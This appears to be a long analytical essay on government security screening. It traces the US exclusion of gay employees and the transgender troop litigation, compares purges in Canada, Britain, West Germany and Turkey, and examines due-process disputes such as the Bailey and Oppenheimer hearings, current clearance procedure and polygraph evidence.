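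Alfred Redl was a real spy, but he was a colonel, and he killed himself after his exposure in May 1913, more than a year before the war. He received large payments from Russia and lived far beyond his salary. Historians who have studied the archives doubt that he was blackmailed into spying. One foreign case from four decades earlier could not show that gay Americans were especially likely to betray secrets, even if the committee's version had been right. The committee also mentioned Nazi and Communist attempts to blackmail American employees, but gave no names and did not say that any attempt had succeeded.

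In 1957 a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden reviewed the service's policy on homosexuality. It said the belief that homosexuals necessarily posed a security risk persisted "without sound basis in fact" (quoted in Daily Kos' *The Crittenden Report Early fairness to the gay community*), and it thought some were "quite good security risks". The board still recommended excluding homosexuals from the Navy, mainly because it did not want the service to move ahead of public opinion. The Navy kept the report from the public for about two decades.

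In 1987 the Defense Department asked its personnel-security research centre to re-examine the question. The centre criticised the military's ban on gay service members in an early study, which Pentagon officials rejected as outside the assignment and members of Congress released in 1989. Another study compared the school, work and police records of people discharged for homosexuality with those of other recruits, and found that the discharged group's records were as good or better in most respects.

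In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, Sarbin (1991) then reviewed the research for the same centre. He found few data to support the belief that being gay makes someone unreliable or disloyal, and observed that officials had been generalising from anecdotes. He concluded that gay people were no greater security risk than heterosexuals, provided they could safely disclose their homosexuality. With this condition, he accepted that a dangerous secret can expose a person to coercion. He recommended judging each case separately, and monitoring investigators in case their own views of homosexuality affected the results.

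Known espionage cases also give the blackmail argument little support. Johnson told Federal Times that nobody has found "a single example" of an American who betrayed government secrets under threat of exposure as gay. The Pentagon research centre's list of 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945 included six identified as gay. They appeared to have the same motives as the others, mostly money and resentment.

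The ban itself may partly explain why there were so few cases, because it removed possible targets. But it was far from complete, as the Hoey committee acknowledged. The gay employees who remained were the ones who hid best, and they had the most to lose from exposure. If the threat of exposure was as effective as the committee believed, some of them should have appeared among the known spies, though some cases may remain undiscovered.

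A British case is better evidence that such blackmail could work. In the mid-1950s, Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men and used the pictures to recruit him. He spied until his arrest in 1962, though the Soviets also paid him. When Soviet agents caught the American columnist Joseph Alsop in a similar trap in Moscow in 1957, he refused to cooperate and reported the attempt to American officials.

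The method is not limited to gay people either. Irvin Scarbeck, a married American diplomat in Warsaw, gave documents to Polish agents after they photographed him with a Polish woman and threatened both him and her. The affair gave a Communist intelligence service the kind of leverage that worried the Hoey committee, but the government did not respond by searching for every employee who had committed adultery.

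The ban also helped to create the danger it was meant to prevent. An agent who threatens to tell an employer that a clerk is gay has no power over the clerk if the employer already knows and does not mind. But if the employer will fire the clerk and record the reason in a central file, the clerk has a strong motive to comply, and he can't ask the security office for help without ending his career. The changes of 1950, from the arrest reports to the rule on resignations, made exposure more damaging and so gave blackmailers more power.

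The ban was not the only reason gay employees were vulnerable to blackmail. A gay employee could still fear prison or losing his family, and Congress could not have removed those fears by changing a personnel rule. But security officers could have let employees disclose in confidence that they were gay, and then asked whether anyone could still use it against them. This would have identified the people a blackmailer might control and reduced their number.

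By the test for political abuse, the government had shown that concealment was linked to risk, but not that homosexuality was. It also treated a gay employee's secret more harshly than a married man's affair. Its security reason might explain removing an official who handled important secrets and feared exposure, but not the general ban.

### How the criterion was undone

The Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny in 1957 because police in California had arrested him a year earlier for consensual contact with another man. He appealed up to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear his case in 1961. He then co-founded the Mattachine Society of Washington, which campaigned against the exclusion of gay employees.

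Kameny had noticed that nobody could blackmail openly gay people by threatening to expose them. In 1969 he represented Benning Wentworth, a contractor's technician whose clearance the Pentagon wanted to revoke. Wentworth told reporters that he was gay, but the Pentagon's examiner still ruled against him. If the government had been worried mainly about blackmail, Wentworth's announcement should have helped him much more than it did.

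The D.C. Circuit decided *Norton v. Macy* in 1969, in a case brought by Clifford Norton, a former NASA budget analyst. Police stopped Norton in 1963 after seeing him pick up a man near the White House, and NASA's security chief questioned him into the early morning. NASA dismissed him for immoral conduct, although his supervisor considered him a good employee. It argued that keeping him might embarrass the agency.

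The court ruled for Norton because NASA had not shown that his conduct affected the agency's work. Judge David Bazelon wrote that enforcing majority morals in employees' private lives was "at war with elementary concepts of liberty, privacy, and diversity". An agency now needed evidence linking private conduct to the job.

Bazelon accepted that the possibility of blackmail might make homosexuality relevant to a job involving classified information. The decision therefore weakened the general ban on employing gay people but left the clearance rules largely intact.

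In 1973, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the Civil Service Commission to change its policy. Two years later, the Commission announced that agencies could no longer reject applicants or dismiss employees for being gay. The State Department ended its ban in the Foreign Service in 1977, according to the National Archives.

The change took another two decades to reach security clearances. The Pentagon still investigated people for longer if they were gay, and three gay employees in Silicon Valley challenged the policy in court after being denied clearances. A federal district judge ruled in 1987 that the policy rested on prejudice and stereotypes. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1990, reasoning that the government could investigate gay people more closely if Soviet intelligence targeted them, even if the Soviets' reasons were mistaken.

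This argument has some merit, because an attempted recruitment is a real event whatever the recruiter believes. But being a target doesn't make someone likely to give in. Foreign services also target people with access to valuable secrets, and that is not a reason to refuse those people clearances. A better response is to warn employees about recruitment attempts and make it safe to report them.

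In 1995, President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12968 banned discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation in decisions about access to classified information. It also barred officials from raising doubts about someone's eligibility "solely on the basis of the sexual orientation of the employee". An adjudicator could still ask whether someone's conduct showed poor judgment or left them open to coercion, but had to ask gay and heterosexual applicants the same questions.

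Clinton banned the same discrimination in federal civilian employment in 1998, and President Barack Obama formally repealed Eisenhower's order in 2017. The military did not admit openly gay people until 2011.

### The exclusion of transgender troops

Courts are now considering a similar dispute about identity and character, over military service rather than security clearances. *Supreme Court faces new questions over trans rights and equal protection* (Watermark Out News, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14183, "Prioritizing Military Excellence and Readiness", on 27 January 2025. The order declared that a transgender identity conflicts with a soldier's commitment to an "honorable, truthful, and disciplined lifestyle", even in private life. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued a policy that presumptively disqualifies people with gender dysphoria, the distress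 a person may feel when their gender identity doesn't match their assigned gender.

The administration defends the exclusion with the claim about honesty and discipline, and by arguing that gender dysphoria and its treatment make people less ready to deploy and fight. The medical argument resembles the case for other exclusions, since armed forces reject recruits for many medical conditions, often without examining how well each person would cope. It also has some factual basis, as doctors associate gender dysphoria with depression and suicidal thoughts. The administration's supporters add that elected officials, not judges, should decide who serves.

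The service members who sued say their records contradict both reasons. Their lawyers describe them as decorated troops who have met every military standard. In their view, the military can examine a person's health and performance directly, so it does not need to infer them from identity.

On 1 June 2026 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit largely agreed with them. Judge Robert Wilkins wrote that the policy appeared to come from "the bare desire to harm a politically unpopular group", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon policy illegally banned transgender troops from military service* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Appeals court strikes down War Department's ban on transgender troops* (2026) reports that he noted the government had not tried to defend its claims about character or give any factual basis for them. The government also had not disputed that the plaintiffs already in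 the military, who had more than 80 commendations between them, had served honourably and posed no threat to national security.

Judge Justin Walker wrote in dissent that courts have neither the expertise nor the authority to decide whom the military may exclude, and that the majority had not explained which part of the military's justification was unreasonable. His objection is strongest when judges reassess medical evidence. It gives less support to the claim that transgender people are dishonest, because the government offered no evidence for that claim to which the court could defer.

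The preliminary ruling protected the plaintiffs already serving but not people who wanted to enlist, although Judge Judith Rogers would have protected both groups. The Supreme Court had let the ban take effect in 2025 while a separate case continued, so the policy still applied to almost everyone else.

On 31 August 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it discharge 29 service members immediately, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump asks Supreme Court to allow immediate firing of 29 transgender military* (2026). Their case is due for trial in January. On 17 November the D.C. Circuit panel again voted two to one, this time against delaying its June ruling while the administration appeals. The order covers 27 people by their lawyers' count, according to WPXI's *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops*. Wilkins said that the government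 had not shown how keeping them would endanger national security.

The administration has also asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling itself. It has some reason for confidence, because the Court recently upheld restrictions affecting transgender people in two other cases, on medical treatment for minors and on girls' and women's sports. Neither case addressed whether a person's identity can be evidence of dishonesty, and the justices could avoid that question here too by deferring to the military.

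## Screening by group or by conduct: Canada, Britain, West Germany and Turkey

The American ban on gay employees applied to the whole group, regardless of how each person had handled secrets. Canada, Britain, West Germany and Turkey have all screened people in a similar way, looking for gay people, Communists or followers of a religious leader. Each government had some evidence of a threat, but the number of dismissals differed widely. Britain's purge of Communists from secret work led to about 25 dismissals in its early years, while more than 125,000 people lost their jobs under Turkey's emergency decrees. The coup attempt Turkey had just survived explains part of the difference, and the design of the screening explains much of the rest.

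### Canada's search for gay public servants

In 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy network that included Canadian officials. The government then set up the Security Panel, a small secret committee of senior civil servants, defence officials and officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The RCMP investigated employees, and the senior official in each department often decided what happened to them.

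The panel first looked for political disloyalty. *"Character Weaknesses" and "Fruit Machines"* (Kinsman, 1995) uses declassified files to trace how the panel moved on to "character weaknesses", a category that included drunkenness and adultery but came to mean mainly homosexuality. Officials made the same blackmail argument as their American counterparts, but the panel's chairman, Robert Bryce, wrote in a 1960 draft memo for the prime minister that investigators had found evidence of only one attempt to blackmail any of the employees for intelligence purposes.

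The panel's members disagreed about how far to go. The foreign ministry and the Civil Service Commission wanted to examine only people in sensitive posts and transfer them if necessary. The RCMP and the defence ministry wanted a wider search. A senior diplomat warned that it could become "a sociological survey in which the security aspects were lost sight of". Most members agreed that the RCMP need not report gay employees to their departments where security was not a factor, but they did not stop the force from collecting names.

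The search spread beyond the civil service partly because officials read the screening policy as forbidding long interviews with gay employees, who were not supposed to learn why the government had acted against them. The RCMP therefore questioned gay people outside government, who named others. Its index grew from about 1,000 names in 1960–61 to nearly 9,000 in 1967–68, and only about a third of the people listed were federal civil servants. Officers also marked gay meeting places with red dots on a map of Ottawa, until it had so many dots that it was practically useless.

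By January 1961 the RCMP had identified about 460 public servants as confirmed, alleged or suspected homosexuals, and about a third of them had resigned or been dismissed. The police called someone "confirmed" only after an admission or a conviction, but for the other two labels they needed only a source they considered reliable. They also investigated employees of agencies with few secrets, such as the Unemployment Insurance Commission.

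Employees had no appeal until December 1963, when the cabinet told officials to be franker with them and allowed their cases to be reviewed. The review took place within the department and then, if necessary, before a board drawn from the Security Panel, the committee that had been urging departments to remove people.

### The fruit machine

Field investigations took a lot of police time, so the government paid Robert Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University, to look for a test that would identify gay people. He reported in 1962 that they had no distinct personality type and that no single test would work, so he proposed combining several. Subjects would look at pictures of men and women while a camera photographed their pupils every half second and instruments recorded their sweat and pulse. Wake also listed words with supposed homosexual meanings, including "bagpipe", "bell" and "restaurant".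 RCMP officers nicknamed the project the fruit machine.

Wake planned to start with 60 people, divided equally among gay men, lesbians, and heterosexual men and women. Once he knew how each group reacted, his team would try to pick out the gay people among subjects it knew nothing about. This was a sensible check, but the researchers never found a method that worked. Pupils also respond to light, and the brightness changed with each slide. The changes in pupil size were often smaller than a millimetre, and the apparatus had to suit people of different heights with different distances between their eyes. Volunteers were also scarce. The RCMP had no contacts among lesbians, and its own officers did not want to serve as the "normals" in case they failed. The government abandoned the project in 1967.

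Better cameras would not have made the test useful. Suppose 30 people in a department of 1,000 are gay, and a test correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of heterosexual people. It would flag 27 of the 30 gay people and 97 of the other 970, so nearly four in five of the people it flagged would be heterosexual. Even a perfect test would have revealed only whom people found attractive, not whether they would give in to blackmail. John Watkins, a former ambassador to Moscow, had faced a Soviet blackmail attempt, and the RCMP found no evidence that he had given in. He died of a heart attack in 1964 after RCMP officers interrogated him.

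### Canada's apology and settlement

The removals continued for decades. In Narcity's *National monument marking LGBTQ+ persecution opens this morning in Ottawa*, Michelle Douglas recalls that the military dismissed her in the late 1980s with papers that described her as "not advantageously employable due to homosexuality". She sued, and in 1992 the military settled and dropped its ban. According to the RCMP's own history of the purge, victims also lost benefits, severance pay and pensions.

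In *Prime Minister Justin Trudeau apologizes to LGBTQ2 Canadians* (2017), Trudeau said that Canada had treated people as a security threat because of who they were, not because they lacked ability or patriotism. A court approved a settlement the following June. It provided up to C$145 million and covered people harmed between December 1955 and June 1996, according to National Defence's *LGBT Purge Class Action Final Settlement Agreement*. The department counted 719 claimants: 629 from the military, 78 from the public service and 12 from the RCMP. Individuals could expect between C$5,000 and C$175,000, according to Xtra's *718 victims of Canada's gay purge have applied to be compensated*. The claimants' lawyer, who had expected more people to apply, told Global News that some feared the process was a ruse to collect information and punish them again.

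The number of people Canada removed is unclear. The LGBT Purge Fund's *Thunderhead, Canada's First Ever 2SLGBTQI+ National Monument, officially opens in Ottawa* (2026) says that the government hunted, harassed and fired more than 9,000. That is close to the number of names in the RCMP's index, which listed names, not dismissals. The true total could still be in the thousands, because the index figures stop in 1968 and the purge continued for almost three more decades. The files Kinsman examined support a figure in the hundreds for the civil service in the 1950s and 1960s.

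### Britain's purge procedure and positive vetting

Canada's early procedures largely followed Britain's, which were quieter than the American ones. In March 1948 Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament that Communists and fascists could no longer do work "vital to the security of the State". By then, Gouzenko's evidence had helped expose the British atomic scientist Alan Nunn May as a Soviet source, and Communists had just seized power in Czechoslovakia.

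MI5, Britain's domestic security service, supplied information about an employee, and a minister decided whether there was a case to answer. The employee could then appear before three advisers, who were retired officials and a former trade union leader. The employee could not bring a lawyer or learn who had informed on them, and the minister could reject the advisers' view. But the rule covered only secret work, and departments tried to find people other jobs, transferring considerably more than they dismissed.

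This procedure depended on what MI5 already had in its files. MI5 had cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs more than once before he confessed in 1950 to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, two diplomats who had spied for the Soviets, fled Britain in 1951. The next year the government introduced positive vetting, in which investigators questioned candidates for the most sensitive posts and people who knew them, instead of only checking whether MI5 had anything against the candidates.

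Positive vetting came to cover character as well as politics, and the Foreign Office and the intelligence agencies refused to employ gay people. The blackmail of John Vassall gave some support to this policy. Parliament removed one of the main sources of a blackmailer's power in 1967, when it legalised most private sex between men in England and Wales, but gay people could not get the highest clearance until Prime Minister John Major ended the automatic bar in July 1991. Officials could still point out that diplomats served in countries where gay sex was a crime, which was a reason to be careful about postings but a weak reason to exclude gay people from the whole service.

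MI5 also secretly vetted BBC staff from the 1930s. The official worry was that subversives might influence broadcasts, especially in a crisis. BBC managers sent MI5 the names of job candidates, and MI5 advised whether they were a risk. Managers marked some employees' personnel files with a symbol resembling a Christmas tree. In 1976 the journalist Isabel Hilton failed to get a job at BBC Scotland, apparently because she had been secretary of an association promoting links with China.

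The BBC could say that it made its own hiring decisions, while MI5 could say that it only gave advice. Candidates did not know they were being vetted, so they could not correct mistakes. The *Observer* newspaper exposed the system in 1985, and the BBC then cut it back sharply.

### West Germany's decree on radicals

On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed to keep people out of public service if they might not defend the democratic constitution. Hostile officials had helped to undermine Germany's previous democracy, the Weimar Republic, and Brandt's generation did not want that to happen again. A legal Communist party, the DKP, had formed in 1968, student radicals talked of a "long march through the institutions", and a left-wing terrorist group, the Red Army Faction, had begun killing police officers.

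The decree covered teachers, postal workers and train drivers as well as people with access to secrets. The hiring authority asked the domestic intelligence service whether it had any damaging information about an applicant. If the service did, the authority usually questioned the applicant before deciding. The decree called for individual decisions, but membership of a group with anti-constitutional aims normally counted as a reason to doubt an applicant's loyalty. Rejected applicants could challenge the decision in the administrative courts.

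By the most widely quoted estimate, the authorities made about 3.5 million checks, rejected about 1,250 applicants, or one for roughly every 2,800 checks, and dismissed about 260 employees. The checks also gave anyone hoping to become a teacher a reason to avoid political meetings. The number of rejections does not measure that effect, though supporters can take the low rate as a sign of restraint. A search for radicals could not have found Günter Guillaume, an aide to Brandt whom police arrested in 1974 as an East German spy, because he had built his career as a loyal member of Brandt's party.

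The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1975 that authorities could consider an applicant's membership of a party that no court had banned. Judge Hans Rupp dissented, arguing that mere membership should not count against the applicant.

Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher in Lower Saxony, belonged to the DKP and stood for election. The state suspended her in 1986 and later dismissed her, though nobody had shown that she pressed her politics on pupils. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), by ten votes to nine, that the dismissal violated her freedoms of expression and association. The majority accepted that Germany's history gave it reason to demand loyalty from officials. But her job carried no security risk, her party was legal, and a dismissed teacher had little chance of finding similar work. The dissenters thought a democracy could refuse to employ an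 official who actively supported a party hostile to its constitution.

The federal government had stopped its routine checks in 1979, and Bavaria was the last state to stop, in 1991. Lower Saxony gave Vogt her job back that year, well before she won her case.

### Turkey's dismissals by decree

On 15 July 2016 part of Turkey's military tried to seize power. The violence killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied ordering the coup. Many independent observers agreed that his followers had spent years building influence in the police and courts, so the government had good reason to investigate them.

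Turkey declared a state of emergency and dismissed public employees by decree, usually by listing their names. The decrees applied to anyone who belonged to, or had any "connection" with, a terrorist organisation or another group that the National Security Council considered a threat. They gave no individual reasons and permanently barred those dismissed from public service. They also removed leftists and Kurdish activists with no apparent link to Gülen.

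Officials treated ordinary activities as evidence, including belonging to a union, having an account at a bank linked to the movement, and using an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. Turkish intelligence said that Gülen's followers were the app's main users, but people had downloaded it more than 600,000 times from public app stores. In December 2017 prosecutors announced that investigators had wrongly linked 11,480 people to ByLock, because other software had redirected their phones to its servers without their knowledge.

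The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) that Turkish courts had treated use of the ByLock app almost automatically as proof of belonging to a terrorist organisation. The case was brought by a teacher convicted of that crime. Officials needed even less evidence to dismiss someone than courts needed to convict.

In January 2017 Turkey's government created a seven-member commission to review appeals and appointed most of its members. The commission issued its first decisions that December, about 17 months after the coup attempt. It worked from written files without hearings, so applicants often had to guess which allegations they had to answer. Semih Özakça, a primary school teacher, went on hunger strike to get his job back, and his weight fell from 86 to 45 kilograms. He ended the strike in January 2018 after the commission rejected his appeal.

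By the time it finished in January 2023, the commission had decided 127,292 applications and accepted 17,960. Even though government appointees dominated the commission, it found that about one in seven applicants should not have been penalized.

### What limited the harm and what enlarged it

| | Canada | Britain, 1948 procedure | West Germany | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | Federal staff, then gay people outside government | Staff on secret work | Applicants and staff across public service | The whole public service |
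| Criterion | Homosexuality | Communist or fascist ties | Doubt about loyalty to the constitution | Any "connection" with a listed threat |
| Who decided | Often the department's senior official | A minister | The hiring or employing authority | The cabinet, by decree |
| Appeal | None until 1963, then an internal review | Three advisers | Courts | A commission from 2017, then courts |
| Number affected | Hundreds of civil servants by the 1960s; no reliable overall total | About 25 dismissed, more transferred | About 1,250 rejected and 260 dismissed | More than 125,000 dismissed |
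| How it ended | Lawsuit ended the military ban in 1992 | Wider vetting gradually replaced it | Governments dropped routine checks, 1979 to 1991 | The emergency ended in July 2018 |

Restricting the British purge to secret work probably did most to contain it. A Communist clerk in a post without secrets could keep his job, and MI5 had no reason to investigate every postman. Transfers also made mistakes less harmful, since an employee moved by mistake still had a salary. Canada's panel considered the same limits, but the RCMP kept extending its search to people who might one day get a sensitive post or might know someone who had one.

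Secrecy spared some Canadians the publicity that ruined Americans, and governments need to protect informants. But it also hid errors from the people best placed to correct them, as at the BBC. West Germany's hearings and courts gave applicants a much better chance to object, though the court that ruled in Vogt's favor did so nine years after her suspension.

The size of the threat matters too. After an attempted coup, a government can reasonably suspend officers who command troops before it has finished investigating them. But the emergency in Turkey did not require permanently dismissing a primary school teacher without giving reasons. Turkey failed the second part of the test for political abuse by naming people first and reviewing their cases more than a year later.

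Membership of a group can still give investigators a useful reason to look at what a person has done in the job, as the judges in Strasbourg did when they considered Vogt's teaching. But examining conduct takes longer than checking membership and won't expose a careful spy who has not yet acted, so a government may have to keep some people away from its most important secrets on suspicion alone. Britain did this in 1948 for a small number of posts and left most of the people concerned in work.

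## Gathering evidence and hearing the accused

The British civil servants investigated in Attlee's purge could not find out who had informed on them, and the FBI could withhold informants' names from Americans who went before Truman's loyalty boards. People who don't know who accused them, or when and where the alleged conduct took place, can do little except deny it.

### Dorothy Bailey's unnamed accusers

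Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the U.S. Employment Service, a job that gave her no access to secrets. She lost her post in staff cuts in 1947 and returned in 1948 on condition that she pass an investigation. Two months later, a regional loyalty board wrote that it had information that she was or had been a Communist and had belonged to two groups on the Attorney General's list. Bailey denied all of it except a short membership in one of the groups. She also admitted going to one Communist meeting in 1932, as a student studying the parties' platforms.

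The D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950) describes Dorothy Bailey's two loyalty hearings. At the first, her pastor and three officials from her agency testified for her, and nobody testified against her. The board still found reasonable grounds to believe she was disloyal and barred her from federal employment for three years. She appealed to the Loyalty Review Board with affidavits from about 70 people. She showed that she had supported the Marshall Plan, which the Communist Party opposed, and had criticised the Soviet Union in 1940, during its pact with Nazi Germany.

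Against this, the board had FBI reports of what unnamed people had said about her. The informants had not sworn to their statements, and some stated only what they believed. One thought she was a Communist because of the people she associated with. Bailey's union had factional quarrels, so she asked whether any of the informants had been active in it. Seth Richardson, the board's chairman, replied, "I haven't the slightest knowledge as to who they were". The FBI had certified five or six of them as reliable, and this was enough for the board to rule against her.

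Bailey sued, and two of the three appeals judges upheld her removal. They reasoned that her demand would force the president to either keep an employee he suspected or expose the people who had helped him detect her. They also held that a government job is not property, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not cover it. They struck down only the three-year bar, which they considered a punishment. Judge Henry Edgerton dissented, writing that any civil servant's livelihood now depended on informers who might be mistaken, malicious or "demented", and that Bailey could not prove an alibi without a date or a place.

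In April 1951 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent. Justice Clark, the former attorney general, did not take part.

The majority was right that naming an informant inside the Communist Party could end that person's usefulness. This was a reason to keep the name from Bailey, but a much weaker reason to keep it from the board deciding her case. The board could have questioned the informants in private, or at least asked the FBI whether any of them belonged to a rival faction in her union. Instead it relied on an FBI agent's opinion of the informants, and nobody at either hearing could question the agent.

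### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had a much fuller hearing than Bailey, with four lawyers and the right to cross-examine every witness. He had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later chaired the main advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. On 3 December President Eisenhower secretly ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the nation's secrets. In his edition of the hearing transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg (2002) concludes that the administration was less worried about those secrets than about an attack from Senator McCarthy if it did nothing.

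On 21 December the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a draft of the charges. They gave him a day to decide whether to contest the charges or quietly give up his consultant's contract, and he contested them. Most of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his donations to Communist causes in the 1930s and 1940s, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

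The three members of Oppenheimer's hearing board spent the week before the hearing reading the FBI's file on him, with help from Roger Robb, the lawyer who would present the case against him. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked to join them, but the commission refused. Garrison also had no security clearance, partly because he applied late, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Robb would not tell him which witnesses he planned to call.

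The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, tracked his mail and noted his movements before, during and after the hearing. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* cites FBI documents suggesting that the bureau also had an informant at the institute in Princeton where he worked. The FBI overheard him discussing his defence with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss, who later voted on the case.

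The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954, and the most damaging testimony was Oppenheimer's own. In 1943 he had told an Army security officer that someone was seeking information about the bomb for the Soviet Union. He had waited eight months to report the approach, invented some of the details, and then refused for almost four months to name the go-between, his friend Haakon Chevalier. The Army had secretly recorded the interview, and Robb had a transcript. Oppenheimer had to answer from memory eleven years later. He admitted making up a "cock-and-bull story". On another day, Robb asked whether hearing a document had refreshed his memory, and Oppenheimer said, "No, on the whole it is confused by it."

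All three members of the board considered Oppenheimer loyal and unusually able to keep secrets. Two of them, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, still recommended against restoring his clearance, citing his disregard for security rules, his lack of candour and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which they found disturbing. The third, Ward Evans, wrote that nothing in the testimony showed that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development, according to Time's *The Atom*.

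**The final decision.** The commission refused to hear Garrison in person and gave him until 7 June to submit a brief. Nichols then sent the commissioners his own recommendation, which put more weight on Oppenheimer's lies, and Garrison had no chance to answer it. Gray had told the participants that the proceedings were "strictly confidential", but the government published 992 pages of testimony on 15 June. Two weeks later, the day before Oppenheimer's contract expired, the commissioners voted four to one against him.

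The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) defended this as "a just hearing" and listed six falsehoods or contradictions. For example, Oppenheimer told the FBI in 1950 that he had not known the physicist Joseph Weinberg was a Communist, but he had told an Army officer in 1943 that Weinberg was one. The commission also objected that he was still seeing Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris in December 1953. It denied that his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had counted against him. General Leslie Groves, who had chosen Oppenheimer to run the wartime laboratory, testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer in 1954.

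The commission had a real case, because lying to a security officer during a spy inquiry is a reason for doubt under almost any vetting system. But the government had known about the Chevalier affair since the war, and the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when Strauss was a member. The commission replied that no board had weighed the information on sworn testimony. That might be a reason to hold a hearing, but it doesn't explain why the government waited until 1953 to begin proceedings. By then Oppenheimer had made enemies over the hydrogen bomb, and McCarthy had become powerful.

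The denial about the hydrogen bomb is also hard to accept because two of the three board members had counted Oppenheimer's conduct over the bomb against him. Thomas Murray, the only Atomic Energy Commission member to call Oppenheimer disloyal, wrote in a separate opinion that the government "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm" for a policy. Henry Smyth, who cast the commission's only vote for Oppenheimer, wrote in his dissent that "powerful personal enemies" had helped to search Oppenheimer's past.

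The government had a simpler way to limit any risk. The physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, so the government could stop consulting him. That would have kept him away from secrets without declaring him unfit to hear them, though the government would have had to give up its contract with him without proving anything.

In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's powers, vacated the commission's 1954 decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer. She found that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had been dead for 55 years, and she did not hold a new hearing on whether he should have had a clearance.

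### Greene v. McElroy

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, managed a private company that made military equipment. The Navy withdrew his clearance in 1953, mainly because of alleged Communist associations. The company had no other work for him, and he could not find another job in aeronautics. At his hearings, the government again used statements from people he could not question.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene, with only Justice Clark dissenting. The Court would not let the government take away a man's profession without a chance to confront his accusers when neither the president nor Congress had "explicitly authorized such procedure". It did not decide whether the government could deny confrontation with such authorisation.

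This left a large gap, as Rachel Brawner found two years later. She cooked at a cafeteria on a naval site in Washington until the commander took away her entry badge on security grounds, without a hearing or an explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four. The commander had authority to control entry to the base, and Brawner could still work as a cook elsewhere, whereas Greene had lost access to most of his profession.

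Eisenhower answered the Greene decision in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which gave contractors' employees a right to written reasons and a hearing. They could also cross-examine people who had made statements against them, with exceptions. An agency could protect a confidential informant if its head certified that naming the source would substantially harm the national interest. It could also use a statement from a witness who was dead or too ill to attend. In these cases, the deciding official had to take the lack of cross-examination into account.

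The order did not cover Bailey, because she was a government employee. Even if it had, the FBI might still have been able to protect the informants, but the agency head would have had to take responsibility for concealing them.

### The procedure today

Clinton's Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, sets the minimum procedure for denying or revoking a clearance:

1. The agency gives the person a written explanation that is as detailed as national security allows. Many agencies call it a statement of reasons.
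2. The person can hire a lawyer or other representative at their own expense, and can request the documents behind the decision and the investigative file. The agency may withhold material that the law protects.
3. The person replies in writing and asks for a review.
4. The agency gives its result and reasons in writing, and identifies who made the decision.
5. The person can appeal in writing to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

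During this process, the person can also appear in person and present documents to an official who did not investigate the case. Unlike a trial-style hearing, this personal appearance gives the person no right to question adverse witnesses. Contractors' employees have that right under Eisenhower's order, and in most Pentagon cases they use it before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals.

| | Federal employees, minimum rights | Contractors' employees, usual Pentagon procedure |
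|---|---|---|
| Who hears the person | An official outside the investigating body | An administrative judge |
| Adverse witnesses | No right to cross-examine them | A right to cross-examine them, with exceptions |
| Who hears the appeal | A panel appointed by the agency head | A three-judge appeal board |
| New evidence on appeal | Depends on the agency | No |

A contractor's engineer can have stronger hearing rights than a civil servant doing similar work, largely because Greene's case concerned private employment and Eisenhower issued his order in response to it. Agencies may give their own employees more than the minimum, but they don't have to.

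An agency head can also withhold any part of the 1995 procedure by personally certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and damage national security. The same official appoints the appeal panel and may decide an appeal personally. These powers are useful when a case depends on a secret source, but they leave the accused with little protection if the agency head already wanted them removed.

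Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented analyst with $60,000 of debt, goes through this procedure. She learns from the statement of reasons that the debt is the problem, so she can correct the amount, show a repayment plan and prove that she reported it promptly. If an informant has accused her of hiding a second loan, she may learn the source of the claim from the documents. But she has no right to see the files of the four analysts who kept their clearances, so she may never learn that the agency treated her more harshly.

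### What a polygraph can find

Some agencies also gather evidence with a polygraph, which records changes in breathing, sweating and heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers lies from these changes, but fear of the test can cause similar ones.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific research, called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". Polygraphs do better in investigating a known event, such as a theft, when the examiner can ask about its details. There they distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfect, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). Screening is harder because the examiner may have no specific event to ask about, and because spies are very rare.

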